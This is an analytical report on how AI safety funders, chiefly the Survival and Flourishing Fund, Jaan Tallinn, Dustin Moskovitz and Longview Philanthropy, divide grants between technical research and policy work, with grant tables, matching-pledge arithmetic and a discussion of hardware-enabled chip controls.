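Applicants who accepted some of their funding in this form received a boost in the calculation, because the algorithm counted the good that the outside money would do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says the programme aims to widen the range of funders in the field, encourage donors who want to give more, and make recipients less dependent on SFF. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) more bluntly describes what was probably the same scheme as an "experiment" to get applicants to raise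 money more widely because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

About 28% of the money recommended in 2025 came with such conditions, so other donors gained some control over SFF's split. A group with wealthy supporters can claim its whole pledge, while an equally good group without them may lose part of it. It isn't obvious whether this favours technical work or policy, because well-known laboratories and campaign groups with many small donors may both find it easier to raise money. In either case, the boost goes to applicants who expect to be good at fundraising, whether or not they are good at making AI safe.

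### Freedom and fairness

SFF divides its money among tracks by values, not by type of work. It introduced the Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024, estimating $1–3 million for each, and by 2026 the estimate had risen to $2–4 million. The Main Track has a larger budget because SFF hopes the track's grants will serve freedom, fairness and many other values together.

To limit concentrations of authority, SFF wanted the Freedom Track to fund projects that protect free speech (including the chance to be heard), privacy, property and freedom of association. It also wanted to preserve the independence of self-governing territories that respect human rights and don't harm others, so that people can try different ways of regulating technology.

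That last condition matters for AI policy because lax rules in one country could allow a dangerous system to harm people everywhere, which is the kind of external harm SFF excludes. Someone could therefore support both local experiments in regulation and a global limit on the most dangerous AI. For less dangerous systems, local experiments and global limits would often conflict, and a Recommender would have to choose between them.

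The Fairness Track's aims include giving the global majority more say over AI, resisting monopolistic practices, preventing conflicts that arise from unfair discrimination, and broadening access to AI and its benefits.

Both technical and policy work could serve these aims. An engineer might protect privacy with better encryption, and a lawyer might do it with a lawsuit. An economist could study monopoly in AI while a campaigner pressed for antitrust action. The aims sound closer to law and politics than to the inner workings of neural networks, so the tracks might attract more policy applicants, but the Recommenders are free to ignore that.

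In practice, Recommenders have often ignored the boundaries between tracks. Every Recommender can evaluate every eligible application, whichever track the applicant flagged. In 2025, the Freedom Track's Recommenders put forward $13.99 million, but applications flagged for freedom, alone or together with fairness, received only $11.82 million from all tracks combined. At least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's total must therefore have gone to applicants who hadn't asked to be considered under freedom. SFF acknowledged that the track totals had become less meaningful.

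In 2026 SFF also planned separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", each with $2–4 million and its own Recommenders. Together they made up 30% of the year's planned budget. The first two are mostly outside AI safety. The third is more closely related, because SFF argues that improving human intelligence would give people another way to keep pace with AI. That round would fund technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how to use it. SFF's argument gives donors who are unsure whether safety research or regulation will work in time a reason to put some money into enhancement instead.

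### The measures Tallinn favours

SFF refers applicants to Tallinn's published priorities, which guide the Recommenders without binding them. His list includes liability laws, a policy measure that would make AI companies pay for harm their products cause. These laws don't depend on regulators understanding the technology in advance, because a court can assess the harm afterwards. They work badly for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, or one that leaves no working courts.

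One critic who had liked the liability proposal told Tallinn that successful lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass. The critic also thought that Tallinn's priorities as a whole put little or no pressure on AI companies to stop reckless development. The critic argued that the priorities were too complicated, that companies would find loopholes, and that most of the measures lacked broad public legitimacy and established means of enforcement. These objections concern controls on companies and would make little sense against a list of technical research topics, which suggests that Tallinn's priorities for AI are largely policy measures.

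SFF's priorities still include some engineering. In 2024 it ran a separate round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", meaning features built into AI chips that could let outsiders check or enforce limits on how people use them. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF sought proposals to develop this technology further and distributed $4.1 million through the round. This is the clearest case of SFF setting aside money for technical work on AI, but its purpose is as much political as technical, because the hardware would make an agreement to limit AI easier to enforce.

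Tallinn's interest in coordination may explain why research alone would not satisfy him. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he discussed the adoption of AI as the delegation of decisions to machines, as well as international coordination and the incentives behind it. Suppose two companies would both prefer to test their systems for another year, but each fears the other will release first. A law, an inspection or a chip that limits both companies might remove that fear, but a better test wouldn't. For anyone who thinks competition is the main danger, the most valuable technical research helps enforce rules or check that rivals are following them.

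The weak point in this reasoning is that a rule can only require precautions that someone has invented. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, liability and inspections might delay it but wouldn't make it safe. The delay could still be worthwhile if researchers used it to work out how, which is a reason to fund both technical and policy work.

Tallinn also seems less worried than Muehlhauser that policy work in particular might backfire. When someone asked about the possible misuse of open-source software, Tallinn (2022) replied in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that negative side effects could spoil the expected value of "pretty much all longtermist interventions", because such projects often aim at effects several causal steps away. If he is right, the risk of backfiring gives a funder much less reason to prefer technical work over policy. But his answer was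 about software, not policy, and the risk may still be larger for some kinds of work than for others.

Tallinn's choices reflect his contacts as well as his arguments. Asked why so much of his money goes to the United States, he said the reason was partly where the good options were and partly "path-dependency". When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. He was talking about geography, but path-dependency could also affect the kinds of work he funds, because someone whose advisers come mostly from an early research community will hear about some opportunities long before others.

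### The pledge and the investments

The commitment for 2020–2024 that Tallinn announced set a minimum for his yearly giving. He tied it to ether, a cryptocurrency:

minimum giving = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether that year

In 2021 ether's lowest price was $718.11, so Tallinn had to give about $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he had to give $42 million, and he gave $51 million, not counting $2 million for administration and software. Using the lowest price made the promise fairly safe, since selling 20,000 ether at any point in the year would have raised at least the required amount. But the minimum could also fall sharply with cryptocurrency prices, regardless of funding needs in AI safety at the time.

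The formula helped determine how much money there was to divide but didn't favour technical work or policy. Recipients could expect more in years when ether did well. The pledge ran until the end of 2024, but by April 2025 Tallinn had made over $4 million in new grants and promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round.

The S-process covers only part of Tallinn's philanthropy. In 2024, SFF's main and hardware rounds together came to about $24 million, slightly less than half of his $51 million total. Since 2024 SFF has also had an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. Money outside the S-process could be split between technical and policy work very differently from money inside it.

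Tallinn also invests in AI companies, and critics object to a donor profiting from the industry whose risks he pays others to reduce. One critic asked him to publish any concerns he had about a company before investing in it, so that engineers considering a job there could judge for themselves and the public could hold its executives to account.

A safety-minded investor can argue that the company would otherwise take the money from someone who cares less about safety, and that a shareholder can raise concerns from inside. These arguments are in tension, because an investor who is easily replaced does little extra harm but also has little power to demand changes. Publishing his concerns would preserve some influence even if the company ignored him in private. It could also make founders less willing to take his money, but that would be a loss only if his involvement had been doing some good.

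Tallinn's investments create a conflict of interest, but they don't clearly push him away from policy. Liability laws, one of his stated priorities, would expose AI companies to large costs and so run against his financial interests. He might still, as an investor, favour rules that let established companies keep operating over rules that would stop them. The critic's complaint that his priorities put little pressure on companies is consistent with that bias, but rejecting strict limits he had previously supported would be much stronger evidence of it.

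### New signals in 2026

SFC's inspection prize is better evidence of what Tallinn wants than most of SFF's grants, because he committed money to one specific idea without waiting for Recommenders to rank it. The company offered $5–20 million for starting "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" inspections, in which leading AI laboratories would help inspect one another under an independent supervisor. Inspectors would check for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks from the laboratory or an AI system escaping the "sandbox", the closed environment in which developers test it.

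Tallinn promised at least $5 million, plus another $5 million to match other funders at a rate of 1:2. If that means one dollar from him for every two from others, they would have to contribute $10 million to release his full match:

$5 million + $5 million + $10 million = $20 million

This gives the top of the range. So Tallinn left half of the largest possible prize for other donors to fund, even in a scheme he chose himself.

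The prize counts mainly as policy work, since it would create an institution and a norm among companies. The inspections would need technical experts and good tests, but SFC is paying for someone to start the inspections, not for research into better tests. A prize also shifts the risk, because SFC pays only if someone succeeds, while a grant to a think tank is spent whether or not any laboratory admits inspectors. The difficulty is getting laboratories to agree. Several million dollars would help a small non-profit organise the scheme, but it is very little to a leading AI company deciding whether to let a rival's staff see its security.

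Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, also published a statement in 2026 about what to expect from the company heading into 2027, covering its operations "in a chaotic world", its attitude to risk and autonomy, and improvements to its tools and procedures. At the same time, SFC was hiring to develop and expand the grant evaluation software, which it had said in an earlier job advertisement was meant to help philanthropists delegate grantmaking to advisers they trust. These plans concern how SFF will make decisions, and they point towards more delegation rather than a fixed share for technical work or policy.

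## Do the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants match those aims?

SFF's grants match the general direction of Tallinn's aims more closely than the details. His published priorities for AI lean towards policy, and policy work received three to five times as much as technical work in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025. In 2026 more of his own money still went to policy, but the gap was so small that classifying one ambiguous grant differently could put technical work ahead. In all three rounds, only a small part of the policy money went to groups that openly campaign to stop or pause AI development.

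### Three rounds, sorted

The table sorts the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for three main rounds into the categories used for Coefficient Giving. The shares again exclude capacity building.

| Round | Technical | Policy | Mixed | Capacity | Outside AI safety, or unclear | Technical share if mixed counts as technical | Technical share if mixed counts as policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
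| 2024 | $1.6M | $8.3M | $3.9M | $3.0M | $3.0M | 40% | 12% |
| 2025 | $4.8M | $15.6M | $3.4M | $4.6M | $6.0M | 34% | 20% |
| 2026 | $16.0M | $16.0M | $6.5M | $10.9M | $13.7M | 58% | 42% |

The listed grants add up to within 2% of the totals SFF announced ($19.86 million, $34.92 million and $63.64 million), so the list can't be missing much. The "outside or unclear" column includes grants for work such as DNA screening and longevity, and grants to groups whose name and stated purpose don't show what they do about AI.

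*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimated that between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of the 2025 round went to AI, based mostly on recipients' websites. The table's four AI categories total $28.3 million for that year, which falls within that range. This is reassuring about which grants count as AI safety, but the earlier count doesn't separate technical work from policy. Its author's count for 2024 was shallower.

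Separating technical from policy work takes some judgement. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, counts as policy here. So does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once did mostly technical research but now works mainly on policy and public communication. If MIRI were counted as mixed, the higher of the two technical shares for 2025 would rise from 34% to 41%, but policy's share would still be larger.

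The largest grants in 2025 show the difference. The AI Futures Project received $2,035,000, the AI Policy Institute $1,635,000 and MIRI $1,607,000. The largest technical grant was $919,000, to FAR.AI, followed by $706,000 to a research group on complex systems. Policy grants averaged about $520,000 and technical grants about $280,000. The technical average is lower partly because SFF supports technical researchers individually, and a single researcher can't use as much money as an institute. John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor each received between $202,000 and $258,000 for their own research.

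SFF's totals and the table both count matching pledges at full value, although some recipients will never collect all of theirs. GovAI's 2025 pledge, for example, was for $696,000, but GovAI chose a matching rate of 0.25x. Under SFF's published terms, GovAI would have to raise about $2.8 million from other donors to receive the full amount. Leaving out every pledge changes the shares for 2025 and 2026 by about four percentage points at most, because technical and policy groups both rely on pledges.

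### The technical money outside the main round

SFF's main round of 2024 understates Tallinn's interest in technical work. That year SFF also gave out $4.1 million through a separate round for hardware guarantees, all of it for technical projects. Tallinn supplied $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1.0 million and another donor, Blake Borgeson, $0.4 million.

The Initiative Committee gave away much more. It consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, according to a copy of SFF's description on Longterm Wiki. Its grants are therefore closer to Tallinn's own choices than those from a round in which he delegates to Recommenders. SFF lists 28 grants from the committee for 2024, worth $16.6 million. About $5.3 million went to technical work, $5.1 million to policy, $1.6 million to mixed grants and $2.7 million to capacity building.

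The committee gave most of its technical total in one grant, $4 million to Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a programme called "Safe AI for Humanity". Without that grant, the committee's technical share would be between 16% and 36%, about the same as in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025.

Technical work made up 37% to 55% of grants across all three sources in 2024, compared with 12% to 40% in the main round alone. So some of the apparent rise in technical funding by 2026 may only reflect grants moving into the main round from the other sources. SFF lists no Initiative Committee grants for 2025 or 2026. If Tallinn stopped making technical grants through that committee, he could have funded more technical work in the main round without caring more about it.

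Even these three sources account for only about $39 million of the $51 million he gave in 2024. The other $12 million or so would change the balance noticeably if most of it went to one kind of work.

### How a $28 million round became a $64 million one

SFF had estimated that its 2026 Main Round, including the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, would distribute $14–28 million, but now expects it to distribute $63.64 million. The three themed rounds, on climate, animals and human enhancement, are separate.

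The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often underestimates how much it will grant. Its announcements show that every round from the second half of 2022 through 2025 exceeded its estimate. The total was 75% above the top of the estimated range in 2025 and 127% above it in 2026.

Dustin Moskovitz made the difference. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications, it named only Tallinn as the funder. In the final list, Moskovitz appears beside him on 70 of the 115 grants. SFF gives two amounts for each of these, apparently in the order of the donors' names. On that reading:

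$25.1 million (Tallinn) + $9.0 million (Tallinn's matching pledges) + $29.0 million (Moskovitz) = $63.1 million

Tallinn's part was therefore almost the same as in 2025, when SFF recommended $34.3 million of his money, and nearly all the growth between the two years came from Moskovitz. Tallinn's money alone would have exceeded the estimate, but only because of the pledges.

The 2026 Main Round was a large change for SFF. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reported that Tallinn had helped direct about $150 million through SFF to more than 300 projects. The round alone equals more than two-fifths of that sum.

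The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports the new total on its home page without explaining why Moskovitz joined. An earlier profile, Forbes India's *Change agents*, offers a possible reason. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna want to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they can, but it keeps growing. They had about $21 billion left after donating more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers, and the fund already had a panel of evaluators and many applications. Joining the round would let Moskovitz give away another $29 million without using much of his staff's time.

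*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new platform on which several donors use the S-process together and choose whose evaluations to follow. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* names both Tallinn and Moskovitz among the platform's first funders. Moskovitz's funding suggests that he wanted evaluators outside Coefficient Giving, but it doesn't show that he wanted a different balance between technical and policy work.

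### Reading the two donors' columns

Including pledges, Tallinn gave $6.9 million to technical work, $9.4 million to policy and $4.0 million to mixed grants in this round. Moskovitz gave $9.1 million to technical work, $6.6 million to policy and $2.5 million to mixed grants. Depending on how much of the mixed grants counts as technical, the technical share is between 34% and 54% for Tallinn and between 50% and 64% for Moskovitz.

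Some individual grants differ much more than that:

| Recipient | Tallinn | Tallinn's matching pledge | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | – | $480,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | – | – |
| GovAI | $552,000 | $274,000 | – |
| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | – |
| Atlas Computing | $2,049,000 | – | $727,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $133,000 | $336,000 | $1,723,000 |
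| Dovetail | $19,000 | – | $1,000,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |

A blank does not necessarily mean that the funder rejected the group. Moskovitz gave GovAI nothing through SFF, but he may have left that funding to Tallinn because he was already supporting GovAI through Coefficient Giving. The same could be true of METR or the AI Futures Project.

Small amounts are also hard to interpret as a sign of a donor's opinion, because one donor's grant can displace the other's. Tallinn gave $19,000 to Dovetail, which does theoretical research on AI agents, while Moskovitz gave it $1 million. Tallinn might think little of Dovetail, or Moskovitz might have funded it first.

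The grants Moskovitz did make are more informative. His largest in the round went to Lightcone, run by Oliver Habryka, who had claimed that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation tightly restricted Open Philanthropy's grants. He also gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, and supported a campaign to pause AI development. If the limits were as tight in 2024 as Habryka said, they had loosened by 2026, at least for money given through someone else's grantmaking process.

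Moskovitz may also have been following the Recommenders rather than a plan of his own. He gave $1.9 million to two longevity groups, which a donor concerned only with AI safety would have had no reason to pick. If he was following them, the technical lean of his column reflects the Recommenders he trusted most and is weak evidence of his own opinion of policy.

### Two grants that could change the result

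Much can depend on a single mixed grant, as in METR's case. SFF gave METR $204,000 in 2024 and $548,000 in 2025. In 2026, Tallinn gave it $775,000 and pledged another $1,426,000, for a possible total of $2,201,000.

In Tallinn's part of the 2026 round, technical work receives 34% of the money if METR and all the other mixed grants count as policy. If METR counts as technical and the other mixed grants still count as policy, the share is 45%.

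The pledge makes the result even less certain. If METR raised no outside money, and so collected none of the pledge, the technical share would be 37% counting METR as policy and 41% counting it as technical. The label would then change the share by only 4 percentage points instead of 11. SFF's total for 2026 won't show whether METR collected the pledge, because the total includes it either way.

Oath Technologies is harder to classify because its purpose isn't clear. It received $2,732,000 from Tallinn, his largest grant in the round before pledges, and $243,000 from Moskovitz. The list gives the purpose only as general support, so the table leaves the grant out of the shares. The money goes through Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up research organisations, so Oath may well do technical work. If it does, Tallinn gave $9.6 million to technical work in 2026 and $9.4 million to policy,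 which puts technical work ahead instead of policy. The round's overall technical share would rise to between 46% and 61%.

### Do the grants show a wish to limit AI?

Tallinn's priorities are more specific than a preference for policy. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) sorts them into "restrictive" and "constructive" efforts. The restrictive ones would slow or control AI through certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training, committees that can veto model releases, liability laws and global off switches. The constructive ones are meant to make AI go well, on the assumption that it is coming anyway. They include safety specifications, AI for health care and "protective moralities" that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people kindly.

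The fund's clearest support for restriction is its grants to groups that campaign to halt or pause AI development. In 2024 MIRI, which argues for a halt, received $54,000 in the main round. In 2025 it received $1.6 million, mostly as a matching pledge. In 2026 MIRI isn't listed as a recipient in its own right, but PauseAI Global and its German branch received $1,535,000. Tallinn paid $1,055,000 of that, which is a large sum for a protest group but only about 3% of his part of the round.

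Grants to two legal groups fit Tallinn's interest in liability laws, though general support can also pay for other legal work. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Legal Safety Lab together received $307,000 in 2024, $251,000 in 2025 and $1,783,000 in 2026. Tallinn supplied $1,230,000 of the 2026 money, almost five times what he gave them the year before.

Funding for hardware work, by contrast, seems to have fallen. In 2024 projects to build controls into chips received $4.1 million from the hardware round and $900,000 from the Initiative Committee. In 2026 the two grants whose stated purpose is AI verification, to TamperSec and Ulyssean, came to $936,000, though Oath or other groups funded for general support might be working on the same problem. Tallinn may have lost interest, or the early projects may have found other money.

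Most of the remaining policy money went to research institutes, think tanks and forecasters. Only some of them favour strict limits on AI. In 2026, SFF gave more than $1 million each to the Foundation for American Innovation and PauseAI, which would probably disagree about a global off switch. A donor that only wanted to restrict AI would be unlikely to choose this mix of groups.

Tallinn also funded his constructive priorities. He gave $297,000 to a healthcare AI project at Berkeley and $315,000 to a group that tries to make AI models more compassionate. The grants reflect his list fairly broadly, but they don't show that he puts restriction ahead of everything else on it. That is roughly what we'd expect, since he publishes his priorities and then lets other people choose the grants.

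### How much depends on the Recommenders?

The recipients change a lot from one round to the next. In 2025, the AI Policy Institute, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project together received $4.9 million, almost a third of that year's policy money. None of the five received a grant in the 2026 Main Round. Some may not have applied or may have found money elsewhere, but it would be odd for one donor to change his mind about so many policy groups in a single year.

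The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan as Main Track Recommenders in 2024, and none of them was among the four it named for that track in 2025. Other Recommenders stayed anonymous, so the panels may have overlapped. There is more continuity elsewhere, since Mowshowitz says he has taken part four times.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a Recommender, describes what this turnover means for applicants. Nobody is responsible for following a group from year to year, and most Recommenders have never done the job before and get little training. The writer thought most of them didn't really understand matching pledges, which were explained only at the end, so their recommendations wouldn't match their views. This is one participant's account and may be exaggerated, but it makes sudden changes in funding less surprising.

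Changing who receives the grants doesn't necessarily change the split between technical and policy work, however. The 2025 round allows a rough test, because SFF published what each track's Recommenders gave each recipient. Sorting those amounts in the same way gives these technical shares:

| 2025 Recommenders | If mixed counts as technical | If mixed counts as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 27% | 14% |
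| Freedom Track | 38% | 21% |
| Fairness Track | 21% | 12% |

All three panels favoured policy, though they often chose different groups. If the Freedom Track's panel had allocated the Main Track's money, the technical share of that money would have been roughly 7 to 11 percentage points higher. The whole round's technical share rose by more than 20 points between 2025 and 2026. Switching between panels as different as those in 2025 could explain about half of that rise, but probably not all of it.

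Moskovitz's arrival explains some of the rest. Without his money, the rise is 14 to 19 points, still larger than the gap between the Main and Freedom panels. The remaining difference could come from better technical applicants, from Recommenders unusually keen on technical work, or from Tallinn moving grants he once made through the Initiative Committee into the main round.

Individual policy grants may depend much more on the panel. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, was one of six Main Track Recommenders in 2026. Under the S-process, one strong supporter on the panel might have been enough for PauseAI to get its million dollars from Tallinn. SFF's list of grants doesn't show which Recommenders supported PauseAI, or whether Tallinn raised the amount himself at the end.

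## How do Longview and other funders explain their balance?

Longview Philanthropy now moves enough money for its choices to affect the whole field. It directed more than $70 million in 2025 and was aiming for about $200 million in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*. According to another advertisement, *People Operations Associate*, over $60 million of the 2025 money went to AI safety, and Longview expects to become the second-largest funder of AI safety if it meets its 2026 target.

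Longview Philanthropy's general statements don't favour either technical research or policy work. *Grantmaking* says only that Longview's AI grants support both. Staff choose problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, much the same tests as Coefficient Giving uses. They then investigate individual grants in two stages and recommend one if at least two team members think it exceptional. A laboratory and a think tank could both pass, and the procedure doesn't set how many of each to fund.

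### What the small donors paid for

Longview's public record on AI comes mostly from the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which it opened in August 2022 so that anyone could give. The fund also covered nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) reports that the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

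The fund applied two tests in addition to Longview's usual ones. The first was whether a project had a "legible" theory of change, meaning a public explanation of how it would do good that many different donors would find convincing. The second was whether the project would benefit from having many donors. For example, a group that advises lawmakers is easier to trust if no single rich person or company funds it. Longview treated the second test as a preference, and grantees often, but not always, passed it.

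Longview Philanthropy has published the fund's grants for 2023 and 2024 with amounts. Sorted by purpose, they come to:

| Year | Technical AI work | AI policy | Policy that is partly or possibly about AI | Nuclear and biological risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $430,000 | $0 | $0 | $302,000 |
| 2024 | $0 | $883,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 |

(Some of these amounts may include money from Longview's other donors, who helped to pay for several of the projects.)

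All the AI money in 2023 went to technical work. It funded METR for automated evaluations, Harvard University for a study of language models' beliefs and guardrails, and FAR.AI, which found weaknesses in a superhuman AI system. No AI money went to technical work in 2024. The largest amount, $733,000, went to six European civil society organisations that had been invited to help draft the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act. Another $150,000 went to the Horizon Institute, which places technology experts in the US government.

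Longview gave three reasons for the European grants: expert advice on the Act was important and easy to explain to donors, the groups needed varied funding to stay credibly independent, and the fund could pay quickly. Only the first is about reducing risk, while the other two are about why this fund was suited to making the grants.

The European grants don't account for the whole shift, because none of the other grants in 2024 was technical either. A change in the fund's tests might explain more of it. When Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, assessed the fund in 2023, it identified two values, legibility and a spread of causes. By the end of 2024 Longview described the benefit of many donors as the second test. That test favours policy, because a think tank loses influence if people believe it speaks for one billionaire, while a method for finding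 flaws in a model works equally well whoever funded it.

If we count the six European groups as one, the fund made at most seven AI grants over the two years, which is very little evidence. Its 2025 grants again covered both kinds of work. The policy grants supported talent for government and talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control. The research grants paid for tests of what AI systems can do, including whether they could speed up biological misuse.

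### Why the list would mislead even if it were longer

A published grant doesn't always show what a donation changed. Suppose the fund gives $100,000 to a technical laboratory that a larger donor was about to support. The larger donor then gives the laboratory $100,000 less and gives that money to a policy think tank instead. The fund lists a technical grant, but the effect is $100,000 more for policy work.

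Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, found that Longview openly expected many of the fund's grants to replace money that other funders, such as Open Philanthropy or the donors Longview advises, would otherwise have given. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* presents this as a good thing, because those funders can then support something else, but warns that donors who disagree with them may not like the result.

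Townsend's report is favourable to Longview and worth reading with some care. Giving What We Can had started the fund, asked Longview to run it and written its public reports, and both organisations were part of the same legal entity at the time. The evaluators had about ten working days per funder, and saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded.

According to the report, Longview had no fixed bar for funding in 2023 and no single measure of how much good a grant did. Staff put the available grants in a rough order and funded the best. With a single list, staff have to compare technical and policy grants directly, which separate teams with their own budgets can avoid. Longview told Townsend that it might change its approach if it started making many more grants. By November 2025 it had supported more than 50 projects that year, and a rough ranking that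 a few colleagues keep in their heads is harder to maintain at that size.

### Private donors get different grants

Donors who give more than $100,000 have access to Longview's private funds, including the Frontier AI Fund. That fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The money supported "research, engineering, field-building, communications, and advocacy", so it reached both technical and policy work, but the description doesn't give the amount for each category.

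Longview Philanthropy sends reports on these funds only to donors. It says this lets the funds support projects that are confidential, ambitious or more likely to produce extreme results, good or bad. Large donors' money can therefore go to projects that Longview would rather not explain in public, whereas Longview needed a public case for spending small donors' money.

Longview publishes too little to judge whether its AI giving as a whole favours technical or policy work. The same staff decide whether to use the private fund, use the public fund or send a proposal straight to an individual donor, according to *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, a 2025 Longview Philanthropy job advertisement. The public fund's list of grants is therefore a selection of those that were easiest to explain. It also covers only a small share of Longview's giving, since small donors gave $1.5 million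 in 2025, about 2% of what Longview directed that year.

Longview could publish more without naming anybody. Its Digital Sentience Fund supports work on whether AI systems could have feelings and what would follow if they did. The fund's manager answered a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum with a rough breakdown of its spending. About half the money had gone to field-building, 40% to research, a little over 10% to work aimed at AI companies, and 10% to other things such as communications and early policy work. These figures add up to more than 110%, so they are very rough. Even so, outsiders would learn more about Longview's balance from a similar comment about the Frontier AI Fund than from the whole list of public grants.

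### The advice points towards policy

What Longview tells wealthy donors is more revealing. Longview Philanthropy claims that filling certain gaps can make a donation several times more valuable than money from existing donors. It recommends three kinds of project:

- those that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full
- those that need, or can only accept, money from a certain kind of donor, such as one from a particular country
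- those that would benefit from having more donors

These are all arguments from neglectedness, so they depend on who else is giving. They could apply to technical work, since a laboratory might want a second funder in case the first one leaves. But they apply more often to policy, where a donor's nationality, business interests and politics affect how people receive the work. Good Ventures has in the past avoided some right-of-centre policy groups, which leaves a gap of the first kind, but it has no known objection to any type of interpretability research.

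Individual donors also have more legal freedom than a private foundation. They can give to an American organisation that spends much of its time lobbying, though they won't get a tax deduction for it. Sending lobbying proposals to these donors would be a sensible way for Longview to match grants with people who can legally fund them. It wouldn't mean Longview thinks lobbying reduces risk more than research does.

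In a November 2025 post, Longview described US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority area that its AI team had supported that year. Its hiring reflects this priority. In 2025 it advertised for one grantmaker in US AI policy and one generalist. Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, from June 2026, sought up to three more people for policy and called the subject "one of our main program priorities". The new staff would help work out what good US policy looks like as well as fund it. Longview was therefore expanding the team before it had fully settled what the team should support, much as Open Philanthropy did in 2020.

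The advertisements don't prove that most of Longview's grantmaking is in policy. Longview may have hired technical grantmakers in other hiring rounds, and policy grants may take more staff time to check.

Longview depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, one of the funders whose gaps it offers to fill. Besides the large October 2024 grant, Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* lists about $4 million in general support, a smaller grant for sharing information about effective giving, and one for AI policy development at the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries. Coefficient Giving has said it is glad to have advisers who work independently of it.

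This needn't make Longview's advice bad. A funder whose main donor won't support some kinds of work might be happy to help another organisation find donors who will. It would be harder for Longview to recommend a group that Coefficient Giving's staff thought was doing harm. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens, because they can't see most of the grants.

### Engineering in the service of a treaty

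Longview's two recent open calls on AI show what it wants more clearly than its general statements do. The first, in 2025, offered $2 million to $10 million for "hardware-enabled mechanisms", or controls built into or around AI chips. Longview's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* lists three purposes for these controls: enforcing export controls, protecting models from theft, and verifying that countries keep to agreements about AI.

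One of the mechanisms would show where a chip is. American export rules ban the sale of advanced chips to some countries, but a buyer can resell or move a chip after delivery. Satellite positioning is easy to fake. Longview preferred a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

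greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away:

200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 km

A smuggler could make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it look closer without extracting the chip's secret key and answering from a different machine. The call therefore also asked for tests of key theft. Longview wanted accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 kilometres, which is enough to identify the country in most cases while keeping the exact location private.

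Another mechanism would make a chip slow down unless it had a valid digital licence. Combined with the location check, this could enforce an export ban automatically, because nobody would renew the licence of a chip that was found in the wrong country. Longview also wanted limits on how fast data can leave a machine. A large model's files run to hundreds of gigabytes, so a thief would need a long time to copy them through a slow connection.

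Longview had in mind a buyer who wants to cheat without getting caught. The hardware can deter such a buyer without being unbreakable, as long as it makes detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. Inspections and cameras can help. Longview didn't expect any of this to stop a hostile state that breaks the rules openly.

This is technical work under the categories used for the other funders, since the money pays for prototypes and attempts to break them. If all of it came from the 2025 AI safety budget, it would be between 3% and 17% of that budget. But almost all the reasons in the call are about policy. Without an export rule or a treaty, most of the mechanisms would have nothing to enforce. Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute had funded similar research through the Survival and Flourishing Fund the year before, so this is one area where several funders agree that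 technical and policy work depend on each other.

The second call, which closed in July 2026, was about extreme concentration of power, in which a small group could use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. In its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, Longview Philanthropy expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, but gave no total. Longview thought hard-to-reverse steps might come within five years, so it wanted projects that produce something useful within months.

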